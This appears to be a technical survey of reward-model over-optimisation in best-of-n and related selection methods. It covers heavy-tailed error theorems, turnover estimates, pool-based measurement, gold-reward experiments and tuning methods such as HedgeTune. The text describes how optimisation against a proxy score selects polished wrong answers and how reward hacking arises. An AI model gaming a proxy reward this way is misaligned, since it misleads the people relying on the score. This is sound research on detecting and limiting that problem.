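Suppose the error follows a Pareto distribution with index 2 and minimum 1. The share of responses with an error above x is then 1/x², and the average error is 2. Errors above 10,000 have a probability of one in 100 million and average 20,000. If a policy raises that probability to 0.001 and scales down all other responses in proportion, the average error rises to about 22. The KL divergence is

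0.001 · log(0.001 / 10⁻⁸) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0105 nats

For comparison, a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats could raise the average of a normal error by at most 0.145 standard deviations. If quality lies between 0 and 1, the policy can change average quality by at most 0.001. Nearly all of the increase in score is therefore error, and a KL penalty barely discourages it.

The optimal policy under a KL penalty is the tilted distribution. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, exp(λS) splits as described above, so the policy's quality rises just as if there were no error. Kwa and colleagues state this for all light-tailed errors, but exponential tails are an exception because they put an upper limit on λ. If that limit is 1 and quality is standard normal, average quality stays below 1.

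The threshold results also require independence and some conditions on the tails. In the heavy-tailed case, the error's tail must be well behaved and sufficiently heavier than the tail of quality. Responses then pass a very high threshold far more often because of one huge error than because of high quality or a mix of quality and error. With the Pareto error above, one extra point of quality makes a response only about 0.2% more likely to pass a threshold of 1,000, so the responses that pass are hardly better than average. With a standard normal error and a threshold of 5, the same extra point makes passing about 110 times as likely.

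El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, as when true quality returns to the base average, and strong when it is harmful.

### What the theorems don't show about training

Catastrophic Goodhart shows that bad policies with high scores and low KL divergence can exist, but training may not find them. To learn from a response with a probability of one in 100 million, a training run would have to sample about 100 million responses, or reach it gradually through other high-scoring ones. Other policies also score highly, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to let both the score and the KL divergence grow, which leaves room for quality to grow too.

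They do expect poor results if a developer applies a function with an upper limit to the average score and then subtracts the KL divergence. A policy with a very high score then has little left to gain except by moving back towards the base model, which returns quality to its base level. They also expect poor results if a developer holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, because a policy can raise its score by making rare bad responses more extreme, and it can free up KL divergence for this by giving up quality. They argue for this second prediction informally but don't prove it.

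Real scores can also be only approximately heavy-tailed, because a language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses. The measurements described earlier mostly point to light tails.

The low-divergence trick doesn't work with best-of-n, because n limits how much more likely any response can become. Best-of-16 makes a response at most 16 times as likely as before, so a one-in-100-million response stays extremely rare. With heavy-tailed errors, true quality under best-of-n still falls back to the base average, but more slowly.

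### When wrong answers have the wider spread

So far we have assumed that the error has the same spread at every level of quality. With real reward models, the scores of wrong answers often have a lower mean but a larger variance than those of correct answers, as in the GSM8K table. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, nearly all of the highest scores belong to wrong answers.

The logarithm of a normal density falls as (s − μ)²/(2σ²). For large s, the s² term dominates, and its coefficient depends only on the variance. Because incorrect answers have the larger score variance here, the ratio of the correct-answer density to the incorrect-answer density goes to zero as s grows, and so does the chance that a top-scoring answer is correct. For large enough n, best-of-n is therefore less accurate than the base model. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law, even though both tails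 are light.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* estimates when wrong answers catch up. A standard normal variable exceeds z with probability of roughly exp(−z²/2). Setting this equal to 1/n gives z = √(2 log n), so the highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). The highest correct and wrong scores are level when

μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n)

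Solving for n gives the turnover estimate:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

For Skywork-Qwen-1.7B on GSM8K, the means of 4.2 and 1.1 and variances of 1.9 and 5.3 reported earlier give exp(9.61 / 1.71), or about 280. For RAMO, the means differ by 1.2 and the variances are 0.49 and 1.4, which gives about 22. RAMO's means are closer together relative to the difference in their standard deviations, so its wrong answers catch up at a smaller n.

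These estimates are very rough. From rounding in the published figures alone, they could be anywhere from about 140 to 600 for Skywork-Qwen-1.7B and from about 10 to 56 for RAMO. The figures also summarise many problems, each with its own turnover point. The formula keeps only the leading term of the approximation, so it leaves out the base model's accuracy and overstates the highest score. For n = 280, √(2 log n) is 3.36, while the average maximum of 280 standard normal draws is about 2.9.

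The turnover is also not the best n, as the paper points out. The table shows what the normal model predicts for Skywork-Qwen-1.7B if half of the base model's answers are correct.

| n | Chance that best-of-n is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 13 | 85% |
| 280 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 64% |
| 3,000 | 52% |

Accuracy peaks near n = 13 and falls below the base model's 50% only after more than 3,000 draws. The paper reports that n*, the formula's turnover point, agreed well with the best n in its simulations, but here n* is about 20 times too large. n* is more useful for comparing reward models than for choosing n.

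The normal model also allows the reverse pattern, in which accuracy first falls and later recovers. This happens when wrong answers have the higher mean but correct ones have the larger variance, a combination the paper found in only 1.4% of its cases.

Gui and colleagues extend the argument to graded quality. If the error is normal but its spread varies with quality, then as n grows, average quality approaches the quality level where the spread is largest. Best-of-n therefore selects bad responses when the reward model's errors vary most on bad responses. In their simulations of this case, quality peaked at n = 4 when the overall correlation between score and quality was 0.5, and at n = 32 when it was 0.8. Rank accuracy at a correlation of 0.8 was 0.83, which would look respectable in a benchmark. At correlations of 0.9 and above, quality did not fall by n = 512. When the spread was largest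 for the best responses instead, quality was still rising at n = 512 in every simulation.

### Is the error independent of quality?

When answers can be verified, there is a simple test of whether the error is independent of true quality, R. Here R is 0 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones. If the error is independent of R, the scores of wrong answers have the error's distribution, and the scores of correct answers have the same distribution shifted upwards. The two groups of scores should therefore have the same variance and shape.

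Real reward models usually fail this test because the scores of wrong answers have the larger variance. Sometimes the shapes differ even when the variances are close. For Pythia-12B's answers to MATH, Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores have variances of 19 for correct answers and 20 for wrong ones, but *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives a skewness of −0.2 for correct answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. This suggests that the wrong answers' scores have a longer upper tail, where a difference does the most harm because best-of-n selects the highest score.

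However, the test shows only that the error depends on correctness. Some of the extra spread among wrong answers may reflect real differences in quality that a 0-or-1 label ignores, so with a finer measure the error might look more independent of quality. This matters less for a user who needs a correct final answer, because correctness is the quality that counts for that user.

Over-optimisation is a second piece of evidence that errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in open reward models, and under their theorems, errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality should not make quality fall. Yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is this dependence, since the features that raise a score undeservedly may also make the response worse. They also mention that a stronger search might find heavy tails in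 the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of quality don't guarantee that average quality keeps rising with the score threshold. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. A response can then reach a score of 10 either by having a quality of 10 or by having an ordinary quality and a large error, and the second is vastly more likely. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the responses that pass levels off. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because among the responses with noisy scores, those with a quality near 1 need the smallest error to pass. With either limit, average quality stays bounded, which it wouldn't if the error were independent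 of quality.

Dependence between error and quality can also change which tails are dangerous. In the dependent model of *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, heavy-tailed errors drive the expected value of the goal towards zero, which is harmful rather than just useless. Among these heavy-tailed errors, those with lighter tails do the damage faster, whereas thicker tails do more harm when error and quality are independent. A tail measurement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the errors relate to quality.

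For verified correctness, we can avoid the assumption altogether. Bayes' rule gives

odds of being correct at quantile u = base odds × (density of correct scores / density of wrong scores)

with both densities taken at the score that corresponds to u. This holds however the errors behave. If the ratio is above 1 at the top of the ranking, the highest-scoring answers are better than average, and if it is below 1 they are worse. Estimating this ratio takes labelled responses from the top of the ranking, and for large n those are a small part of any pool.

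## Measuring over-optimisation

The means and variances of the scores for correct and wrong answers give only a rough idea of where selection starts to lower quality. If we have quality labels for a large pool of responses, we can measure this directly by plotting the average true quality of the selected responses against n and looking for where it starts to fall.

### Estimating the curve from a pool

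1. Draw K responses to each prompt from the model you will deploy, with K preferably at least four times the largest n you might use.
2. Score every response and label its quality.
3. For each prompt, calculate the average quality of best-of-n for every n from 1 to K.
4. Average these curves over the prompts and find the peak.
5. Put an interval on the fall from the peak to n = K, allowing for the search that found the peak.
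6. Draw no conclusions about any n above K.

For step 3, we could draw n responses from the pool at random, keep the highest-scoring one and repeat this thousands of times. A formula gives the average over all possible draws at once. Put the K responses in order from lowest to highest score, and let Rⱼ be the quality of the response in position j. That response wins if we draw it and the other n − 1 draws all come from the j − 1 responses below it. The average quality of the winner is therefore

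V(n) = sum over j from n to K of Rⱼ · C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Gao and colleagues used this estimator and credited it to the 2021 paper on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing the web.

Six responses to a maths problem, ordered from lowest to highest score, are wrong, wrong, correct, correct, correct and wrong. Best-of-3 can draw 20 different sets of three from this pool, and it selects the highest-scoring response in the set it draws. The response in position 3 is selected from only one set, the one that also contains positions 1 and 2. Position 4 is selected from three sets, position 5 from six and position 6 from ten. Positions 3, 4 and 5 are correct, so best-of-3 is correct for 10 of the 20 sets.

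| n | Possible draws | Draws with a correct winner | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Accuracy peaks at n = 2 and falls to zero at n = 6, because a draw of all six responses always includes the top-scoring one, which is wrong.

The responses must be drawn without replacement. Any n different responses from the pool are n independent draws from the base model, so the estimate is right on average for every n up to K. Drawing with replacement can pick the same response twice, which makes selection look weaker than it is. In the pool of six, six draws with replacement miss the top response 33% of the time, so the estimated accuracy of best-of-6 is 33% instead of zero.

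If responses tie, we give each the average quality of the tied group, which has the same effect as breaking ties at random. Suppose the top two responses in the pool of six tie. One is correct and one is wrong, so each counts as 0.5. Best-of-2 accuracy rises to 63%, and best-of-6 accuracy rises from zero to 50%.

The same labelled pool gives a curve for soft best-of-n. With all K responses as the draws, the average quality is the sum of R · exp(λS) divided by the sum of exp(λS). If the six responses score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, accuracy is 50% at λ = 0, 53% at λ = 0.25 and 35% at λ = 1. A different spacing of the scores would change these figures but not the best-of-n table. The result also approximates tilted sampling, provided that responses too rare to appear in the pool account for little of the tilted probability.

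The estimates become noisier as n approaches K. At n = K, the curve depends only on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. At n = K/2, the top response is selected in half the draws, the next in a quarter, and so on, which makes the estimate about as precise as an average of three responses per prompt. At n = K/4, it is about as precise as an average of seven, which is why step 1 uses a factor of four.

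### Testing whether a fall is real

The highest point on an estimated curve is usually high partly by luck, which is another case of the winner's curse. Even if true quality were the same at every n, the estimated curve would usually end below its peak. An ordinary 95% interval for the difference between the peak and the end doesn't account for the peak being chosen from the same estimates, so it indicates a fall in quality too often.

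Gui and colleagues use simultaneous intervals, which allow for the search over n. To compute them, we resample the prompts about 2,000 times, keeping all the responses to a prompt together, and recompute the curve each time. The spread of the recomputed curves gives a standard error for the difference between V(n) and V(K) at each n. For each resample, we then record the largest change in this difference at any n, measured in standard errors from its original value. If 95% of these largest changes are below c, the interval for the fall is the estimated fall plus or minus c standard errors.

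For a single comparison, c would be about 1.96, and for ten independent comparisons it would be about 2.8. Neighbouring points on a best-of-n curve are strongly correlated, so the right value is usually between these. Gui and colleagues count a peak followed by a fall as real only if the whole interval is above zero.

Quality may have fallen even if the interval includes zero. With about 500 prompts, the intervals around the two clearest falls in the real-model tests extend 3 to 4 percentage points either side. A test of that size could easily miss a real fall of two points, and halving the interval's width would take about four times as many prompts.

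Plotting the average label at each rank also helps. Gui and colleagues prove that every turn in the estimated best-of-n curve comes with a turn in this plot, however noisy the data. Someone can therefore always trace a fall in the curve to specific ranks and read the responses there to find out what the reward model is overrating.

No interval covers values of n above K, where responses too rare to appear in the pool can still cause a fall.

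### Replacing human judges with a gold reward model

Besides the trained summarisers described earlier, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had people judge summaries chosen by best-of-n with several different scores. One was ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The preference rate peaked at a smaller n, and at a lower level, when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by their reward models. Each combination of reward model and n needs new human comparisons, which limits how many anyone can test.

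Gao and colleagues wanted enough measurements to fit curves, so they replaced the human labelers with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, they always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They generated 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used each proxy's score to select responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter language model and recorded the gold scores of the selected responses.

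As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. A simple formula fitted the curves well:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score is measured in standard deviations from the base model's average. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, so d depends only on n. The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gain diminishes.

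The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to the base model's average at twice that d. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the divergence at that point is four times its value at the peak. If the best n is 16, for example, the formula predicts that the whole gain is gone by about n = 4,200.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then tested it on best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and its predictions held up. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, but it doesn't justify extrapolating other curves, because all the experiments used closely related models and the same gold model.

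Both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, so proxy size predicted the peak gold score. More training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using a 6-billion-parameter language model to write the responses reduced the gain from selection, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

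The team also trained language models against the proxies with reinforcement learning, and a slightly different formula, d(α − β log d), fitted those results. Reinforcement learning reached a given gold score, and began to over-optimise, at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n. The KL divergences for best-of-n come from a formula that gives an upper bound, so exact figures would make the difference larger. When the team plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. The KL divergence at which one method starts to lower the gold score is therefore a poor guide to the safe limit for another.

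Most of the training runs had no explicit KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would have. This is surprising for anyone who relies on a KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues warn that the result could depend heavily on the training settings. The training algorithm, PPO, limits how far each update can move the model, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained.

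### What a gold reward model can't show about people

The gold model's labels in these experiments were always consistent, because the response with the higher gold score always won. Human labelers sometimes disagree, so a proxy probably learns less from the same number of human comparisons.

A gold model is also learned and has its own errors. It was trained on people's comparisons of ordinary responses, but best-of-60,000 returns very unusual ones. When the gold score falls at large n, people might also find the responses worse, or the gold model might be underrating them. Human preference could peak at a smaller or larger n than the gold score does.

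A small disagreement between the proxy and the gold score can make best-of-n select far fewer correct responses while barely lowering the average gold score. Suppose gold scores follow a standard normal distribution, half of all responses are correct, and correctness is unrelated to the gold score. The proxy equals the gold score, except that it deducts 0.2 points from every correct response. With best-of-64, the average gold score of the winners drops only from 2.34 to 2.33, but the share of correct winners drops from 50% to about 38%. The deduction changes the winner only when a wrong response is within 0.2 points of the best correct one, so each change lowers the winner's gold score by at most 0.2 points. Such near-ties are common among the top scores in a large draw.

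This proxy would look almost perfect in an experiment that measured only gold scores, but checking a sample of the winners for correctness would reveal the problem.

### Verified coding and maths problems

Programs can check large numbers of answers without a gold model. Gui and colleagues applied the pool method to the verified half of PPE, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues with 32 responses to each prompt. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, giving 65 pairings of model and task. The tasks were maths, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and short Python programming problems (MBPP+).

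For each pairing, they compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses (the top eighth) with the share among all 32. In 59 pairings, the top eighth was at least as accurate as the whole pool. In the other six, all on MBPP+, wrong answers were overrepresented in the top eighth. The table shows these six, with differences in percentage points.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Top eighth minus whole pool | Peak n | Fall from peak to n = 32 |
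|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.54 | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 0.48 | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 0.39 | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-RM-7B meets the strict definition of a peak followed by a fall. Its accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 0.059 lower by n = 32, with a simultaneous interval from 0.018 to 0.100. This definition excludes the worst results, which came from the last four reward models in the table. Their rank accuracy is below 0.5, so even best-of-2 did worse than a random draw, and their curves have no initial rise. When Gui and colleagues compared a smaller n with n = 32 on separate prompts and corrected for the number of pairings, the evidence for a loss remained for all of the six models except Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B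 and InternLM2-1.8B.

The results for Eurus-RM-7B depend on which language model wrote the programs. On programs by Llama 3 8B, the top eighth was 13.0 points more accurate than the whole pool, and accuracy fell by only 1.1 points after its peak. On programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top eighth was 12.7 points less accurate than the whole pool, and accuracy fell by 17.8 points after its peak. The other five reward models also did well on programs from some language models and badly on programs from others. A curve measured on one base model can therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same reward model and task.

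The wrong programs in the top eighth were polished, like answer E in the leap-year example. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and describe what it does. They were also more likely to come with an explanation outside the code, but less likely to include examples or tests. The comparison doesn't prove that polish raised the scores, because other features may differ too.

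Changing the size of the top group made little difference. With the top two responses instead of the top four, all six pairings remained negative and one science pairing also became negative. With the top eight, Eurus-RM-7B moved just above zero. All six also stayed negative under 200 random ways of breaking ties.

As a check on the method, the team included a crude baseline that scores answers by length. On all five tasks, wrong answers were overrepresented in the top eighth of its scores, so the test can detect a bad scoring rule. The real reward models did much better outside programming. However, all 13 reward models and the four language models that wrote the responses date from 2024 or earlier, and the pools provide no evidence about n above 32.

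### A fall caused by the input format

Gui and colleagues also built larger pools by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Four reward models each scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. With the question included, no reward model showed a fall that passed the test on either set.

One reward model, from the open Tulu 3 family of language models, over-optimised when it scored answers without the question. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, and had fallen by 6 percentage points by n = 256. The obvious explanation is that a reward model can't judge an answer without knowing the question. To test this, the team scored the answers two more ways, once with the question replaced by the words "[Question omitted]" and once with a question from a different problem.

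| Input to the Tulu reward model | Rank accuracy | Top 1% minus whole pool | Peak n | Fall by n = 256 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.74 | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 0.58 | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Placeholder and answer | 0.70 | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question and answer | 0.61 | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

Replacing the question with a placeholder gives the reward model no more information about the problem than leaving the question out, but it prevents most of the fall. The main difference is the format. A reward model is normally given a conversation in which a user asks something and an assistant replies. In the answer-only test, the answer took the place of the user's message, so the conversation was unlike those the model was trained on. Gui and colleagues conclude that the missing question can't explain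 the fall by itself.

The answer-only format doesn't fully explain the fall in accuracy either. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B scored the same answers in the same format, and its accuracy was still highest at n = 256. On GSM8K, the Tulu model's rank accuracy without the question was only 0.57, but its accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The fall seems to occur only with a particular combination of reward model, task and format. The highest-scoring answers in the failing test were shorter than the rest, so a preference for long answers didn't cause it. They were also less likely to contain a clearly marked final answer.

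The move from 64 to 4 is approximate. These are the best values among the sizes the team tested, and the exact peaks are at 68 and 3. With the question included, the curve is so flat near its peak that the data don't show whether n = 64 or n = 256 is better. The peak at 3 or 4 is much better established, since it barely moved when the team estimated it in other ways.

The practical risk for developers is a formatting mistake. If software puts an answer in the wrong part of the conversation template, a reward model that is safe at n = 256 can become harmful beyond n = 4. Developers can check for this by inspecting the exact text the reward model receives before blaming the model itself.

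### Curves up to n = 8,192

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* has the largest n among recent tests with verified answers, using pools of 10,000 responses. The problems cover school and competition maths, formal proofs and programming. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy over all problems rose from 0.326 at n = 32 to 0.373 at n = 8,192. The results start at n = 32, so this rise doesn't include the gain from the first 32 draws. Over the same range, accuracy rose by 0.028 to 0.060 for the other three reward models in this set of results.

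On average, these four reward models did no harm even at very large n. But accuracy fell steeply on a subset of the data, from 0.158 to 0.037 for the 1.7B model. The paper describes this subset only as the datasets "where reward hacking occurs" and gives no rule for choosing them.

The missing rule matters because selecting problems by their results can create a fall out of nothing. Imagine a useless reward model that ranks the 10,000 responses to each problem in random order. By chance, the top response is correct on some problems and wrong on others. If we keep only the problems where it is wrong, accuracy must fall at large n, because a draw of n responses includes the wrong top response with probability n/10,000. If a share p of responses are correct, the accuracy of best-of-n on the chosen problems is

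p · (1 − n/10,000)

The last column of the table gives this value, with p set so that it matches the subset at n = 32.

| n | All problems | Subset | Useless reward model, chosen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.326 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 256 | 0.351 | 0.163 | 0.154 |
| 1,024 | 0.361 | 0.151 | 0.142 |
| 2,048 | 0.366 | 0.133 | 0.126 |
| 4,096 | 0.371 | 0.103 | 0.093 |
| 8,192 | 0.373 | 0.037 | 0.029 |

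The two right-hand columns are very similar, so choosing the problems after seeing the results could produce nearly all of the steep fall for the 1.7B model. That fall is therefore weak evidence of a systematic fault. The similarity doesn't prove that the paper chose its subset this way. For the 4B version of the reward model, accuracy in the subset fell only from 0.252 to 0.179, much less than this rule would produce.

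Over-optimisation is still likely on some of these problems, because wrong answers had the lower mean score and the larger variance in about 71% of the paper's cases. To measure how often it happens by n = 4,096, we could split each pool into halves of 5,000 responses, use one half to find the problems where accuracy falls, and measure the fall on the other half. Falls caused by a single wrong response that happened to score highest would mostly disappear in the second half.

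### How little of this evidence comes from people

Few best-of-n studies from 2025 and 2026 have people judge the results as n grows. The two sets of 2026 curves described above use verified answers, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a gold reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used human ratings, and Frick and colleagues collected human votes, but neither team used them to judge best-of-n. We therefore know much less about where over-optimisation begins for open-ended writing and advice, where no program can check the answer.

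Cost is probably the main reason. Suppose people prefer the best-of-16 response to an ordinary one 60% of the time, and the best-of-256 response 55% of the time. An experiment would need about 1,500 independent comparisons at each n to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A full curve, with several values of n and several reward models, would take tens of thousands of comparisons.

The pool method can reduce the number of labels, because best-of-n rarely returns a low-scoring response. In a pool of 64, the best of 16 is one of the 16 highest-scoring responses 99.5% of the time. For n of 16 or more, labelers could rate just those 16, so 500 prompts would need 8,000 ratings instead of 32,000. At smaller n the lower-scoring responses matter more, but labelers can rate a random sample of them to estimate their average quality.

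## Choosing how strongly to select

How we can choose n or λ depends largely on how many labels we have, and labels cost money. If we have labels for a pool of responses, we can try different settings and keep the one that gives the best quality. Otherwise, we have to assume that we can tell from the scores alone when selection becomes harmful. We start with the rules that use labels.

### Capping n with labelled responses

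The simplest rule is to cap n at the peak of the measured best-of-n curve. If we choose the peak and measure its benefit on the same prompts, the benefit will look too large, so Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each pairing of reward model and task in half. Their pools had 32 responses per prompt.

1. On the first half, compare the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the accuracy of all 32.
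2. If the top four are less accurate, choose whichever n from 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 gives the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise, keep n = 32.
3. Measure the accuracy of the chosen n on the second half.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

For comparison, they also tuned soft best-of-n, which picks a response at random but favours those with high scores. They used all 32 responses and replaced the scores with their quantiles, then chose λ on half the data and tested it on the other half. The table shows the gain in accuracy over best-of-32, with 95% intervals.

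| | Cap on n | Soft best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| All 65 pairings | 0.0085 (0.0019 to 0.0168) | 0.0068 (−0.0003 to 0.0156) |
| The six failing pairings | 0.092 (0.052 to 0.138) | 0.092 (0.051 to 0.134) |

The six failing pairings, all on programming problems, account for essentially all of the cap's average gain, since 6 × 0.092 / 65 is 0.0085. They contribute just as much to the gain from soft best-of-n, so soft best-of-n must have lost about 0.002 on average on the other 59 pairings. This loss is small, and the difference between the two methods is within the margin of error.

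In four of the six failing pairings, accuracy was highest at n = 1, which means not using the reward model. These four account for about 80% of the gain across the six, so the procedure is useful mainly for finding tasks on which a reward model lowers accuracy.

The cap can fail in two ways. Step 2 checks only whether the top responses are worse than average, so it misses cases where accuracy falls far below its peak but stays above the base model's. The cap also depends on the base model that wrote the labelled responses, so a new base model needs a new labelled pool.

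### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, can set n for best-of-n, λ for soft best-of-n or μ for best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses. It works as follows:

1. Collect responses with both a score and a true-quality label.
2. Replace each score with its quantile u.
3. Write the average true quality of the selected response as a function of the setting.
4. Use a standard root-finding method, such as bisection, to find where the derivative of this function is zero.
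5. For best-of-n, round the answer to a whole number.

For best-of-n, step 4 solves

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The left-hand side is the rate at which average quality changes with n, treating n as continuous. In the leap-year example, it reaches zero at about n = 6.2, which rounds to the correct answer of 6. For soft best-of-n, quality and score quantile must have zero covariance among the selected responses. For best-of-Poisson, the average of Q(u) · (u − 1 + u/(μu + 1)) over the selected responses must be zero.

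HedgeTune's λ multiplies quantiles, which range from 0 to 1, so a developer who applies it to raw scores could get much stronger or weaker selection than intended.

A zero derivative could mark a peak or a trough, and there might be several of each. Khalaf and colleagues rely on a theorem which says that, as selection gets stronger, average quality either always moves in one direction or turns exactly once. The theorem has three conditions:

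- True quality is bounded and never negative.
- For any two strengths, the ratio of the stronger selection's density to the weaker one's rises with u.
- The derivative of the log density with respect to the strength is continuous and strictly increasing in u.

Best-of-n and best-of-Poisson meet the second and third conditions. However, the theorem is too strong as stated, because it puts no condition on the shape of the calibration curve. Suppose responses are correct if their score quantile is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and wrong otherwise. The accuracy of best-of-n is then

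0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| n | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 45 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

This example meets all three conditions, yet accuracy changes direction twice. With bisection between n = 10 and n = 1,000, HedgeTune would return 45, which is close to the worst possible choice. The single-peak result of Gui and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring the calibration curve itself to have only one peak.

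Checking the quality on both sides of the answer is an easy way to guard against this. For best-of-n, the pool formula already gives the quality at every n, so root-finding is more useful for λ and μ, which can take any positive value.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial fault. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and scored them with a reward model. They set true quality equal to the score except among the highest-scoring responses, where quality fell as the score rose. When this fault affected the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n for n of about 50 or more. The fault gives the calibration curve a single peak, so the test doesn't include the kind of curve on which HedgeTune could go wrong.

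Their second test measured quality with a gold reward model. They trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and added 25% label noise in some runs. Each model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where over-optimisation occurred, a well-chosen n, μ or λ avoided the decline. Some reward models matched the gold model so poorly that the best setting was λ = 0, which means no selection. These tests show that a good setting often exists, but not how well the method works when people judge quality.

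### Soft best-of-n as a remedy

With a fixed λ, soft best-of-n limits the damage that a rare overrated response can do. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, it can make any response at most

n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−λ))

times as likely as before. As n grows, this limit approaches exp(λ). With λ = 3, no response can become more than about 20 times as likely however many we draw, while best-of-1,000 can make one up to 1,000 times as likely. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, use the logarithm of this limit as an upper bound on the KL divergence.

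They also study regret, which is how far the average true quality of the selected responses falls short of the best achievable. Their analysis measures the reward model's inaccuracy with a "tilted error":

(1/λ) · log E[exp(λ(R − S)²)]

where R and S are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and E is the average over the base model's responses. When λ is close to zero, this is the mean squared error. As λ grows, it approaches the largest squared error on any response. For example, suppose the squared error is close to 0 on 99% of responses and close to 1 on the rest. The tilted error is about 0.01 for very small λ, 0.18 for λ = 5 and 0.54 for λ = 10. Stronger selection therefore makes rare, large mistakes count for more.

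Aminian and colleagues conclude from their theory and experiments that soft selection helps most when the reward model is poor. Their theory compares upper bounds on regret, and a method with a smaller upper bound doesn't always have lower regret.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, using robot actions instead of text. At each decision, a robot-control model proposed 75 short sequences of actions. A simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress. The team introduced three kinds of error into the simulator's predictions and ran 600 simulated episodes for each setting. "Safe" is the share of episodes in which the robot finished its task without breaking a safety rule, and "violation" is the share in which it broke one.

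| Error in the predictions | Best-of-75: safe | Best-of-75: violation | Soft: safe | Soft: violation | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% | 16 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% | 8 |
| Object positions are noisy | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% | 2 |

Without any selection, the robot finished safely in 43.8% of episodes and broke a rule in 10.3%. Soft selection did modestly better than best-of-75 in all three rows. If the episodes are independent, a difference of 4 percentage points has a standard error of about 3 points. The table shows favourable values of λ from the four tested on the same episodes, which makes the gains look larger. No single λ was best throughout, and λ = 0.5 lost most of the benefit of selection.

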